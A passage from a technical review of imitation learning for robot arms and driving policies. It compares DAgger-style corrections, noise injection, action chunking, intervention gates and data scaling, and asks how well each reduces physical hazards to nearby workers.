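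How operators gave corrections mattered too. When they took over completely instead of pushing on the handle, the same kind of network succeeded in 55% of book trials and 40% of belt trials. Other ways of using the corrections did worse. Retraining the original policy on all the data, as DAgger prescribes, lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points on the books and raised it by about 5 on the belt, averaged over the collection methods. Xu and colleagues think the 150 demonstrations outweighed the few corrections. Fine-tuning the policy on the corrections alone lowered its success rate by 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt.

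The researchers also tested whether repeated rounds of correction and retraining help. One version of the small network learned from all 50 correction episodes at once. Another learned from 20, then from three more batches of ten, each collected while the robot ran the updated policy. The second version became unstable, operators had to push harder and harder, and the final policy failed every time by inserting the gripper too high. This is one task and one kind of network, but it is a warning that DAgger's loop can fail in practice even though theory recommends it.

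Retraining on everything is even less practical for a VLA, whose developers may have pretrained it on thousands of hours of recordings that nobody else can access. Engineers can still add corrections when they fine-tune. In the simulated comparison by Xiao and colleagues, π0 gained more from corrections than from the same amount of extra nominal data. This suggests that corrections help large models too, although π0 still failed in more than half of its episodes.

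### Shaking the expert instead

All the methods so far need a trained policy before anyone can record a correction. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this is not always necessary. An engineer can instead disturb the expert during the original demonstrations:

1. Record half of the runs normally.
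2. In the other half, add a small random amount to each command before the robot executes it.
3. In the disturbed runs, save the command that the expert gave, without the disturbance.
4. Train one policy on both halves with ordinary behaviour cloning.

In the example of the vehicle with possibly reversed steering, random pushes would make even a perfectly steady driver correct course, and those corrections would show which way the wheel works. The policy learns from the corrections and does not copy the pushes.

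The proof requires the robot to be stable under the expert's control, so that the expert can recover from a small push. The robot's motion, the expert and the learned policy must also all be smooth. The robot need not be stable when left alone. If σ is the size of the disturbance, then

$$\text{deviation from the expert's run} \;\le\; C\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$ is the total squared error per run on the mixture of normal and disturbed data, the deviation is also a squared distance, and $C$ does not depend on the horizon. The earlier exponential growth with $T$ is gone. Doubling the disturbance cuts the limit to a quarter for the same training error, so larger disturbances are better, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the system is.

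Random noise works here because it affects the robot through the same commands as the policy's errors. If the commands can easily push the robot in some direction, the noise often moves it that way and the recordings cover that direction well. If they can hardly push it that way, the noise rarely moves it there, but the policy's errors also build up slowly in that direction.

The normal runs are still necessary. Suppose a skilled operator always ends up exactly above the centre of the box. In the disturbed runs the gripper is nearly always slightly off-centre, so a policy could fit those runs well and still behave strangely at the exact centre. Zhang and colleagues prove that learning from disturbed runs alone can leave an error that does not shrink, however closely the policy fits those runs.

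The tests used two simulated bodies, with trained software controllers as the experts. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that cannot tip over sideways, a large enough disturbance improved cloning about as much as DAgger and DART did. DART shapes the noise to resemble the learned policy's own errors. Recording the disturbed commands instead of the clean ones was catastrophic. The share of normal runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

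The Humanoid is harder to control, and an episode ends when it falls. On this task, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's poor results to poor rollouts by the learned policy, the problem that Ross and colleagues' expert mixture was meant to reduce. If the humanoid falls early, the expert has little worth correcting. Zhang and colleagues ran only five rounds of DAgger, with β starting at 0.5, so DAgger might have matched plain noise with a more careful schedule. They suggest that DART shaped its noise too aggressively.

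No person operated the controls in these experiments. A person whose robot does not quite follow their commands may start to overcorrect, for the reasons Kelly and colleagues give, and the saved commands would then no longer be clean. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in every direction may not suit very dexterous tasks. Shaking the box-moving arm's gripper while it holds a box of glass would be unwise.

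### When committing to several actions is enough

Some robots need no extra data. Many policies already output action chunks, and Zhang and colleagues prove that executing a whole chunk before taking a new observation can by itself prevent errors from growing exponentially. This result requires the robot to be open-loop stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies out even without correction.

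Suppose an offset that is left alone shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step. The policy reacts in the wrong direction and adds back 0.15 of the offset, so if it reads the offset at every step, the offset grows by a factor of 1.05 each time, as in the bottom row of the drift table. Now suppose the policy plans several commands at once, as if its reaction were halving the offset at each step. The planned reactions are then 0.15, 0.075, 0.0375 and so on, as fractions of the offset at the start of the chunk. They fade while the arm's own damping continues to act on the offset.

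| Commands executed before looking again | Factor per chunk | A 1 mm offset after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 131 mm |
| 2 | 1.02 | 2.7 mm |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.01 mm |
| 10 | 0.48 | less than 0.001 mm |

The table leaves out the new errors the policy would make along the way. It shows why the chunk has to be long enough, since the offset still grows with a chunk of two commands. In the theorem, the required length increases only slowly as the robot takes longer to settle or the policy reacts more sharply. Beyond that length, the total deviation is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task. The theorem assumes that the policy's plans would be stable in the model of the world they imply, even if that model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this stability in their experiments and still saw the benefit.

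Many robot arms are open-loop stable in the relevant sense. If the policy outputs target positions for the gripper and a fast controller moves the motors to them, the arm returns to the planned path after a bump. If the policy outputs velocities instead, a sideways offset persists, so the arm is not open-loop stable. A box that has begun to slip isn't either.

In a simulated task of hanging a tool on a stand, with 100 demonstrations from a software expert, success rose sharply when the arm executed several commands before taking a new observation. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first command helped much less. On HalfCheetah, which has no low-level controller to keep it steady, executing several commands at a time worked very badly.

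On the tool task, success fell again when the chunks became very long. The longest chunks Zhang and colleagues describe, 32 commands at 20 per second, keep the arm on its plan for 1.6 seconds. An arm moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel about 1.3 metres in that time without using a new image. That is harmless in a simulator, but beside a worker, the same chunk that prevents drift also delays the robot's response to the worker's hand.

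### Which hazards this removes

These methods can remove some hazards. In the drift example, if corrections or noise taught the policy to remove a tenth of its offset at each step, the arm would stay clear of the shelf's upright for as long as it ran.

Corrective methods such as DAgger reduce drift by supplying expert actions in states close to the task path, and their guarantees apply to the workspace where the engineer collected the data. If an engineer ran ten rounds of DAgger on quiet mornings, when nobody was reaching into the shelf, the arm could learn to centre itself over every empty place and still lower a box onto a hand.

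## Why do corrections stop short of the most dangerous states?

An operator can correct a robot only in states that the robot reaches. Engineers keep robots out of the worst states, and in some of those states no correction would help. Better data collection methods could reduce this problem but would not eliminate it.

### Operators take over before the danger

In human-gated DAgger, each recording starts when the operator loses confidence in the policy and takes over. A careful operator takes over early, so the states closest to danger never enter the data.

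In the drift example with $g = 1.05$, the arm hits the shelf's upright when it is five centimetres off course. If the arm makes three decisions a second, the operator's caution has this effect:

| Offset when the operator takes over | Time left before the collision | Offsets in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 10 seconds | up to 1 cm |
| 3 cm | 3.3 seconds | up to 3 cm |
| 4.5 cm | 0.7 seconds | up to 4.5 cm |

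Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that later takeovers produced worse training data, even though they cover more offsets. They trained a simulated humanoid on three equal-sized sets of corrections, which differed in how late a software expert had stepped in. The policy scored 4,165 after short delays, 3,714 after average ones and 3,343 after long ones.

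They explain this with a robot that veers towards a tree. An expert who steps in just before the crash shows how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the path. The same probably applies to the shelf, where an operator who takes over at 4.5 centimetres records a hard swerve. The arm passes through an offset of one centimetre on its way back, but by then it is moving in the right direction. The policy needs examples of what to do at one centimetre while the arm is still drifting outwards.

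Early takeovers also have a drawback. If the worker knocks the arm four centimetres off course, a policy trained only on early corrections has no example of how to recover.

People also intervene late by accident. In a driving simulator, the human experts sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover by itself, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because people start to trust it. If so, the box-moving arm's operator would be slowest in the later rounds, when failures are rare.

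A late takeover still contains useful information, because it shows that something went wrong shortly before. Zhu and colleagues use this in three steps:

1. After each takeover, the operator rates how late it was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (the crash has happened or nobody can prevent it).
2. A network learns a cost for each state and action. A stretch of driving that ended in a takeover should cost more than a stretch without one, provided the operator was at least as tolerant during the stretch that ended in the takeover.
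3. The policy learns to match the expert's actions where they exist and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

The table shows the share of simulated drives that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it. People supplied the corrections.

| Road | Human-gated DAgger | With the learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

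Part of the highway gain came from extra unsupervised drives in which the car was free to crash. Without them, the highway figure was 50%. Nobody could collect such runs with a robot operating beside a worker.

When the hazard is a shelf, engineers can choose when operators take over from the robot. They could wrap the shelf's upright in foam and have operators take over at every distance, including after contact. No responsible engineer would allow this with a person's hand in place of the upright, so the recordings will not include the closest approaches to people.

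### Mistakes that the expert cannot undo

DAgger's guarantee, $\mu T\varepsilon$, is useful only while the recoverability μ is small. Once a load has fallen, the expert can no longer help, and μ approaches the full cost of the run.

The comparison with cloning needs a cloning bound that allows for very costly outcomes. Let $R$ again be the most that the total cost of a run can vary. The chance of any mistake in a run is at most $T\varepsilon$, and mistakes can add at most $R$ to the run's total cost. This gives the bound $RT\varepsilon$, as stated by Foster and colleagues, which becomes the familiar $T^2\varepsilon$ when $R$ equals $T$.

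The table uses $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so a completely failed move has a cost of 100. As before, both methods have the same ε, which favours DAgger.

| Worst effect of one wrong action | μ | DAgger's bound | Cloning's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper is off-centre and the operator realigns it | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| The box breaks at decision 60 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| The arm knocks the box off the conveyor at the first decision | 100 | 10 | 10 |
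| The arm injures a hand, counted as 1,000 failed moves | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

DAgger's advantage disappears in the last two rows, where both bounds amount to assuming that every mistake leads to the worst outcome. Corrections may still make the harmful mistake rarer, but the theorem no longer shows that they help.

More data cannot remove this limit, because a robot cannot undo some mistakes, such as breaking a box. But μ depends on the machine and the workspace, so an engineer can reduce it by changing either. An arm that moves slowly and stops on light contact might bruise a hand that a faster arm would crush.

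Recordings of the moments before an irreversible event may be enough. When a box starts to slip, the operator can lower it back onto the conveyor. A policy that reliably does the same will not drop the box, so nobody needs to record what to do after a drop. In the proof, a mistake adds cost only where the policy and the expert disagree, so if they agree on the last few decisions that can still save the box, the irreversible cost never arises.

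This requires some warning before the event, and Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *SafeLoop* that warning signs precede many hazards. They trained a network to predict how likely a hazard is in the near future and how soon it will occur. It covers hazards to the robot's body, such as collisions, and to objects, such as drops. A second network uses these predictions to decide whether to continue, save the arm's current position as a safe one, or move the arm back to a saved position. After a move back, the VLA tries again.

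In 384 simulated runs of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, the share with a body hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. This suggests that most of these hazards were predictable early enough to avoid, though about a quarter still occurred.

Lou and colleagues acknowledge that moving the arm back does not undo an irreversible change to an object. Drops also pose a timing problem. Their system decides what to do roughly once a second, and a box that falls from one metre lands in less than half a second, so the warning would have to come while the robot still held the box.

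The predictor also needs examples of the hazards it predicts. Lou and colleagues trained it on runs that contained hazards, labelled by the simulator or by people watching robot clips, and a new type of hazard needs new labelled examples. An engineer can easily produce examples of a slipping box by dropping some boxes, but nobody can injure people's hands to collect examples.

### Events that the policy does not cause

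DAgger is good at finding a policy's own errors because the policy keeps making them, but how often a person reaches into the workspace does not depend on the policy.

Suppose the worker reaches under a descending box once in 2,000 moves, which is every ten working days at 200 moves a day. Ten rounds of DAgger with 20 moves each have a 9.5% chance of including at least one such event. Collecting 50 examples would take about 100,000 moves, or 500 working days. In each example, an unfinished policy would be lowering a box over a real hand, with only the operator's reactions to prevent an injury. The wait might be even longer, because people probably keep their distance from a robot they know is still learning.

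In a simulator, engineers can choose how often hazards appear. For example, Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, put 40 other cars on each training track of a racing simulator, so their policy met traffic constantly. Real roads also have plenty of ordinary traffic, but rare events, such as a child running out between parked cars, are as much of a problem for driving as the hand is for the box-moving arm.

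An engineer could also stage the event without putting anyone in danger. A helper standing out of the arm's reach could use a long pole to slide a padded dummy hand under the box on every move. At about 33 seconds a move, 50 examples would take half an hour instead of 500 working days.

The dummy may not be a good substitute, however, because the policy might learn to stop for foam on a pole rather than for real hands, and a helper following a plan moves more predictably than a busy worker. A mechanical block that keeps the box well above the shelf would allow recordings with real hands, but only with the box at that height.

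Staging or simulation can largely solve the practical problem that outside events are rare. A more basic problem is that engineers must think of an event before they can stage it. DAgger spares them from guessing where the policy will go wrong, but they still have to guess which outside events might happen.

### Running an unfinished policy on a real robot

Collecting corrections in the states a policy reaches requires letting the policy control the robot before it is reliable. The original DAgger chooses at random whether the expert or the policy makes each decision, so the policy is as likely to be in control just before a collision as at any other moment. Several groups have replaced the random choice with a gate, a rule that gives control to the expert when the policy seems unreliable.

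The simplest gates measure disagreement between the policy and the expert. In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho trained a second network to predict from the camera image whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's. The expert drove whenever the network predicted a difference above 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. The difference exceeded this threshold in about a fifth of the initial training images. With this gate, even a policy trained by cloning alone drove the test tracks without failure. The expert was in control 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it.

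Zhang and Cho conclude that a policy can learn in this way without any catastrophic experience. But their measure of disagreement covered only steering, so a car that steered correctly but failed to brake for the car ahead would have counted as safe.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) point out in *EnsembleDAgger* that any fixed limit on how far the learner's action may differ from the expert's is too strict in open space and too loose near an obstacle. They also reason that experts keep away from danger, so an unfamiliar state is more likely to be near it. They therefore added a second condition based on doubt, measured by how much several networks disagree, as in Kelly and colleagues' warning signal. The learner could act only if the networks roughly agreed and their average was close to the expert's action.

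On a simulated pendulum, the disagreement limit alone let the learner act in scattered regions, some of them dangerous, where it matched the expert by chance. The doubt limit kept the learner close to states in the training data.

Menda and colleagues also studied the tradeoff between safety and coverage, using a simulated two-legged runner. Looser limits let the learner control the body more often, which produced a better learner but lowered the joint score of the learner and expert acting together. Under the strictest limits, the expert makes every decision and the data are ordinary demonstrations, while with no limits the learner acts alone, however badly. For the same loss in joint score, limiting the learner's doubt produced a better learner than limiting its disagreement with the expert.

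In *CubeDAgger* (2025), the expert supplies an action at every step, which reduces delays when control changes hands. A human expert would then spend long stretches steering with no effect on the robot, and Kelly and colleagues argue that people label actions poorly in those conditions.

Disagreement among the networks can also fail to reveal the hazards that matter most here. Lowering a box onto the shelf is the arm's most familiar movement, so if none of the networks responds to the hand, they will all produce the command to keep lowering. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes familiar states are safe, which is wrong when the expert must often work close to danger.

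*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator. A car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert judged a takeover necessary, but the networks' disagreement stayed below the limit. This single example does not show how often such gates fail.

The paper's own gate uses the expert's actions to learn where the policy tends to differ from the expert and to predict such differences before they occur. After 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the resulting policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%. Policies trained with two gates based on the networks' disagreement succeeded in 58% and 60%. The expert was a neural network, and no people took part.

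Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined doubt with an estimate of the risk that the policy will not complete its task. The user sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the robot asks for help when the current state's doubt or risk is above the level that only 1% of its earlier states exceeded. They tested the method on threading a ring over a peg in simulation, with 100 runs per policy and no human help during the test:

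| Training method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 |

An automatic gate does not have to produce worse data than a person who chooses when to step in. On a physical cable-routing task, ThriftyDAgger, which uses such a gate, succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and human-gated DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

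Risk here means failing the task, so the estimate could be low even when an arm pinches the worker's fingers, as long as it still puts the box on the shelf. The budget also depends on how much time the supervisor has, regardless of how dangerous the workspace is.

A recent successor works with VLAs on real robots. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a separate model that estimates from the camera images how far the task has progressed. The gate calls a person in either of two cases:

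- Progress has fallen almost steadily over 75 steps, by at least 5% of the whole task.
- Progress has shown no upward trend over 225 steps.

Li and colleagues tested π0.5 on four tasks, such as stacking blocks, with 20 runs per task. After two rounds of corrections with a new gate, successes rose from 39 to 51 of 80 runs. ThriftyDAgger reached 42 and another gate reached 44, so the ranking is uncertain. The new gate has the advantage of needing no retraining when the policy changes.

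The gate's weakness is that it reacts late. At 20 steps a second, 75 steps take nearly four seconds, and a dropped box lands well before then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate asks for help only after signs of failure appear, which limits its use where the stakes are high.

They also note that some other gates learn from recorded failures, which may be impossible to collect where safety matters. Such a gate has the same gap in its data as the policy it is meant to protect. Zhang and Cho's partial answer is that judging whether a road is crowded is easier than driving on it. Detecting a hand near the box may likewise need far fewer examples than learning what to do about it. The run-time filters that Wilkinson and colleagues and Agarwal tested need no recorded failures, because they work from distances to obstacles.

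Engineers could make collection much safer with a filter like this, or with a gate that stops the arm until the operator responds. But better engineering can't remove the trade-off between safety and coverage, because any state that a filter or gate prevents is also missing from the data. If a filter always stops the box 20 centimetres above a hand, the policy can learn to stop there, but it will have no corrections for anything closer, so the engineer would have to leave the filter running when the arm is deployed.

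## Can more demonstrations of the same kind fill the gap?

To collect corrections, someone has to run an unfinished policy and supervise it. Recording more clean demonstrations is simpler and safer, and developers already do it on a huge scale. How much the extra demonstrations would reduce harm depends on where a robot's hazards come from.

### Which harms clean recordings can reduce

Let $q$ be the chance that the policy drifts into a hazardous state during an episode, and $r$ the chance that an outside event creates one. Let $h$ be the chance that the policy then does something harmful. If hazards are rare,

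$$\text{harm per episode} \approx (q + r) \times h$$

As a made-up example, suppose that for the box-moving arm $q$ is 1%, $r$ is 0.2% and $h$ is 50%, where $r$ includes knocked boxes as well as the worker's hand. About 60 moves in 10,000 would then end in harm.

Clean demonstrations mainly lower $q$ by teaching the policy to follow the operator's path more closely. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues' theorem, the share of runs that depart from the operator falls in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. The table assumes that $q$ falls at the same rate.

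| Recorded moves | $q$ | $h$ | Harmful moves in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 50% | 60 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 15 |
| 20,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 10.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 200, plus training that lowers $h$ | 1% | 5% | 6 |

The first tenfold increase in recordings removes three quarters of the harm. The next tenfold increase removes much less, because outside events cause most of the remaining harm. In this example, a policy that drifts often but responds well to hazards is safer than one that never drifts but responds badly to them.

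Clean recordings can remove at most $q/(q+r)$ of the harm, which is 83% here. If outside events were as common as drift, the limit would be 50%. Tests of robot arms rarely report the two rates separately, so we don't know which case is more typical.

The formula simplifies in two ways. A policy may respond better to its own drift than to a hand, so $h$ should be two numbers. Clean recordings may also lower $h$ a little, for example if operators steer widely around objects and the policy learns to do the same.

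### Rare states and absent states

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, studied what happens when the number of demonstrations is unlimited. They distinguish three regimes, using the example of a drone that learns to fly through a forest:

- **Easy:** The network is flexible enough to copy the expert exactly. With enough data the imitation error falls to zero, so the best strategy is to collect as much as possible.
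- **Goldilocks:** The network cannot copy the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the policy will reach, at least occasionally.
- **Hard:** The network cannot copy the expert exactly, and the policy may reach states that the expert never visits. Errors can then compound as $T^2\varepsilon$, and only further access to the expert can prevent this.

In the Goldilocks regime, the result depends on how much more often the policy visits a state than the expert does. Let $C$ be the largest such ratio over all states. With μ again the recoverability, behaviour cloning satisfies

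$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min\{C\,\mu\,T\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon\}$$

Suppose the gripper ends up tilted in 1 in 50 of the policy's moves and 1 in 200 of the operator's, and no other state has a larger ratio. Then $C$ is 4. With the earlier values of $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and μ = 5, the bounds are:

| Largest ratio $C$ | Bound on the extra cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 20 or more | 10 |

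When $C$ is 20 or more, the occasional visits no longer improve on the quadratic bound. Ten times as many recordings from the same operators would not change how often they tilt the gripper, so $C$ would fall only if the policy drifted less.

A state that operators reach once in 2,000 moves will appear about once in 2,000 recordings and ten times in 20,000, but a state that they never reach will be missing from both datasets.

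To get more out of the rare states, Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see which states it visits, then giving more weight in training to demonstrated states that it visits more often than the expert did. If the weights are accurate, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the horizon. The method needs no new expert data, but it cannot help with states that are missing from the demonstrations.

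Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications. But in simulation, plain cloning with 25 expert runs came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks, and on HalfCheetah it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. They conclude that these popular benchmarks are too easy to show the problems robots have in practice.

The arm's own drift may well fall within the Goldilocks regime, because operators also drift off course during demonstrations, but encounters with the worker's hand fall outside it if every demonstration was recorded when no workers were nearby.

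### Clean demonstrations and corrections on equal budgets

Hu and colleagues compared more clean demonstrations with other uses of the same recording effort. They trained a first policy on an initial batch of full demonstrations, then added data of one of three types:

1. More full demonstrations, recorded in a single batch.
2. Rounds of corrections collected with human-gated DAgger.
3. Rounds in which the operator first returns the robot to a familiar state and then completes the current step. The episode ends there, so the policy does not continue from a state that the operator helped to create.

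At each budget, every method got the same number of recorded frames. The physical tasks were hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container, and packing a burger into a takeout box, and the fourth task was a simulated assembly. Each task has three to seven steps that depend on one another. Each policy got 60 trials on the physical robot and 100 in simulation.

The recover-then-correct data worked best, and human-gated DAgger came second. On the shirt task, the final recover-then-correct policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials after five hours of data, with a 95% interval of 66% to 87%. Hu and colleagues report that this method was at least twice as data-efficient on that task as adding full demonstrations. They tested the full-demonstration method only on the shirt task and in simulation, because collecting that much data for every task was too expensive.

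With recover-then-correct data, early failures also quickly became rarer from one round to the next. Adding full demonstrations reduced them less consistently, especially in simulation.

A simple model shows why recovery matters so much on long tasks. Suppose that one attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and that after a failed attempt the policy gets back to a good starting position with probability $c$ and tries again. If every attempt is equally good, the chance $s$ of eventually completing the step satisfies

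$$s = p + (1-p)\,c\,s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,c}$$

| Policy | Completes one step | Completes all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% success per attempt, no recovery | 60% | 8% |
| 70% success per attempt, no recovery | 70% | 17% |
| 60% success per attempt, recovers from 90% of failures | 94% | 72% |

Extra clean demonstrations might move a policy from the first row to the second, while learning to recover can move it to the third. Backing a hanger out of a collar also needs less precision than inserting it, so a policy may learn to back out from fewer examples. In the experiments, later policies succeeded more often and made more recoveries in their successful runs, and the two were roughly linearly related.

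Hu and colleagues also compared their shirt result with two policies from other groups that had far more data:

| Policy | Training data for the task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Recover-then-correct | 5 hours | 78.3% |
| ALOHA Unleashed | 5,345 demonstrations, about 89 hours | 75.0% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours | about 63.6% |

The comparison is suggestive but rough. The groups used different robots and networks. The 89-hour figure is based on one minute per demonstration and leaves out 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task that were also in ALOHA Unleashed's training data. Hu and colleagues estimated 63.6% from a diagram, since GR-3's developers reported partial progress instead of full success. GR-3's robot also had to turn its base to reach the clothes rack. The three-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

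The five-hour budget also leaves out some human effort, because it excludes runs in which nobody intervened. Someone still had to supervise those runs, and the successful ones became training data. Still, the total with supervision included would have to be about 18 times as large to match ALOHA Unleashed's estimated 89 hours.

These figures don't measure harm. In one simulated run, a policy trained only on full demonstrations kept pressing with excessive force until the parts fitted together, and the run counted as a success. A physical robot doing this could break a part or pinch someone's fingers.

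A policy that has learned to back away from failures is probably less likely to do this, so recovery data might lower $h$ for hazards that the arm causes. But the policies that learned to recover also took the longest to finish their successful simulated runs. A longer episode gives a worker more time to reach into the workspace, which raises $r$.

### Sixty days of driving

Driving research faced this question earlier, and its simulators count collisions. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a policy for the self-driving company Waymo on about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous human driving. The policy received a simplified map of the road and vehicles, so it did not have to interpret camera images.

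Plain behaviour cloning handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane-following in simulation, but it did badly when a car was parked at the side of the road. The recordings contained no collisions, and Bansal and colleagues argue that a policy can learn to avoid them only indirectly from such data.

They then took recorded drives, moved the car up to half a metre off its path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and computed a smooth route back. They also penalised the policy for predicted collisions and for leaving the road, and reduced the influence of imitation, either by halving its weight or by ignoring it on a random half of the examples. Each test had 20 variations.

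| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered after a displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | About half | None |
| With displaced examples | About half | Half, at lower speeds |
| With displaced examples and penalties | About half | Half, at lower speeds |
| The same, with half the weight on imitation | About half | All |
| The same, ignoring imitation on half the examples | 10% | All |

The fourth policy recovered from every displacement but still hit the parked car about half the time. Preventing drift and responding well to an obstacle were separate problems here, which is why the formula separates $q$ from $h$. However, the last policy did worse than the fourth when approaching a slow car at high speed, where it sometimes tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road.

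The policy trained by cloning alone made smaller prediction errors than the last policy on held-out recordings of human driving, but it drove much worse.

Bansal and colleagues did not vary the amount of data. They found that 60 days of driving was not enough for cloning to work with their network, but more data might have helped.

### When more data made driving worse

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in a simulator on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program. In their NoCrash test, an episode fails if the car hits anything with more than a set force or does not reach its goal in time.

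Ten hours of demonstrations gave the best results in most conditions, including dense traffic and an unfamiliar town. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that extra hours mostly repeat the most common behaviour. All the recordings came from a town with 2.9 kilometres of road. At an average speed of 10 kilometres per hour, 100 hours of driving would cover this road about 345 times.

In one driving study, a failure became more common as the training data grew. A car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped at the next time step. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it sometimes stopped and never moved off. Adding a second objective, predicting the car's speed from the image, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Spencer and colleagues describe a similar loop with braking, in which one mistaken press of the brake leads to the next.

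A car that won't move may be fairly safe, at least off a motorway, but NoCrash counts it as a failure just like a crash. So we can't tell from the success rate alone whether the policies trained on more data crashed more often. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds, one policy had many more collisions, while the other timed out more.

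The recordings included the right responses to people, but that was not enough on its own. The expert program slowed down when a pedestrian was within 15 metres and stopped when one was within 5. In the familiar town, the policy trained on ten hours of recordings succeeded on 97% of empty-town episodes and 42% of dense-traffic episodes. In a new town with new weather, it succeeded on 90% and 24%, respectively.

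The policies also reacted better to vehicles of common models and colours than to unusual ones. A policy trained on many right hands and a few gloved ones might have a similar weakness.

### What changed with larger datasets

These experiments are old and used networks that are small by current standards. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) pointed out that researchers still did not know how extra data affects driving in rollouts, so it used a simulator to test policies trained on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving.

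Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 310 times as much as Bansal and colleagues had. As they increased the computation spent on training, the model's loss fell along a power law, meaning that each doubling of computation reduced the loss by a constant factor. Performance in simulated rollouts also improved. That improvement is the best evidence in favour of scale, because in a rollout the car's own actions determine what happens next.

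The study by Baniodeh and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of more data, however, because the model's size and the amount of computation grew at the same time. The researchers also filtered the recordings for variety rather than sampling quiet drives at random, and included construction zones, emergency vehicles and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists.

Unlike most robot demonstrations, ordinary recordings of city driving contain many responses to outside events, because drivers have to slow for people and give way. More recordings of this kind can lower $h$ as well as $q$. Recordings of an operator moving boxes in an empty room contain no such responses.

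For a given amount of computation, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model, so driving models do better with a smaller network and more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because driving models need more data to learn the less common situations. More hours of driving, or better-chosen hours, could supply those situations. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding scenarios at random.

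### Scaling laws for robot arms

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest studies of this kind on robot arms. The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on physical robots. The main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They tested every policy on objects or in rooms that were absent from its training data.

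Performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of different rooms and objects. For a fixed set of rooms and objects, more demonstrations soon stopped helping:

| Rooms, each with its own object | Demonstrations after which performance levelled off |
|---|---|
| 8 | 400 |
| 16 | 800 |
| 32 | 1,600 |

In each case the limit was about 50 demonstrations per room. With 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms, policies for four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new rooms with new objects, which is strong evidence that variety helps. Collecting such data for two further tasks took four people one afternoon.

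The box-moving arm already has 200 recordings at one conveyor with the same boxes, and more of the same may not help. Recording at other conveyors and shelves would probably help more. But the arm would also have to perform well for a very long time, and removing the last few errors takes a lot of data. Lin and colleagues extrapolate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 different pairings of room and object, or nearly 60,000 recordings at 50 demonstrations each.

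The scores also don't measure harm. Testers gave each step of a task up to three points, depending on how well the robot did it, so a policy could earn full marks for pouring water and still knock over a glass on the way. The new rooms varied in lighting, background and stray objects, which is a useful test of changed surroundings but doesn't show whether the arm would stop for a hand.

### The case for recording much more

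The evidence from robots does not rule out that very large datasets would substantially reduce harm. If drift causes most accidents, lowering $q$ removes most of the harm without anyone having to run an unfinished policy beside a worker.

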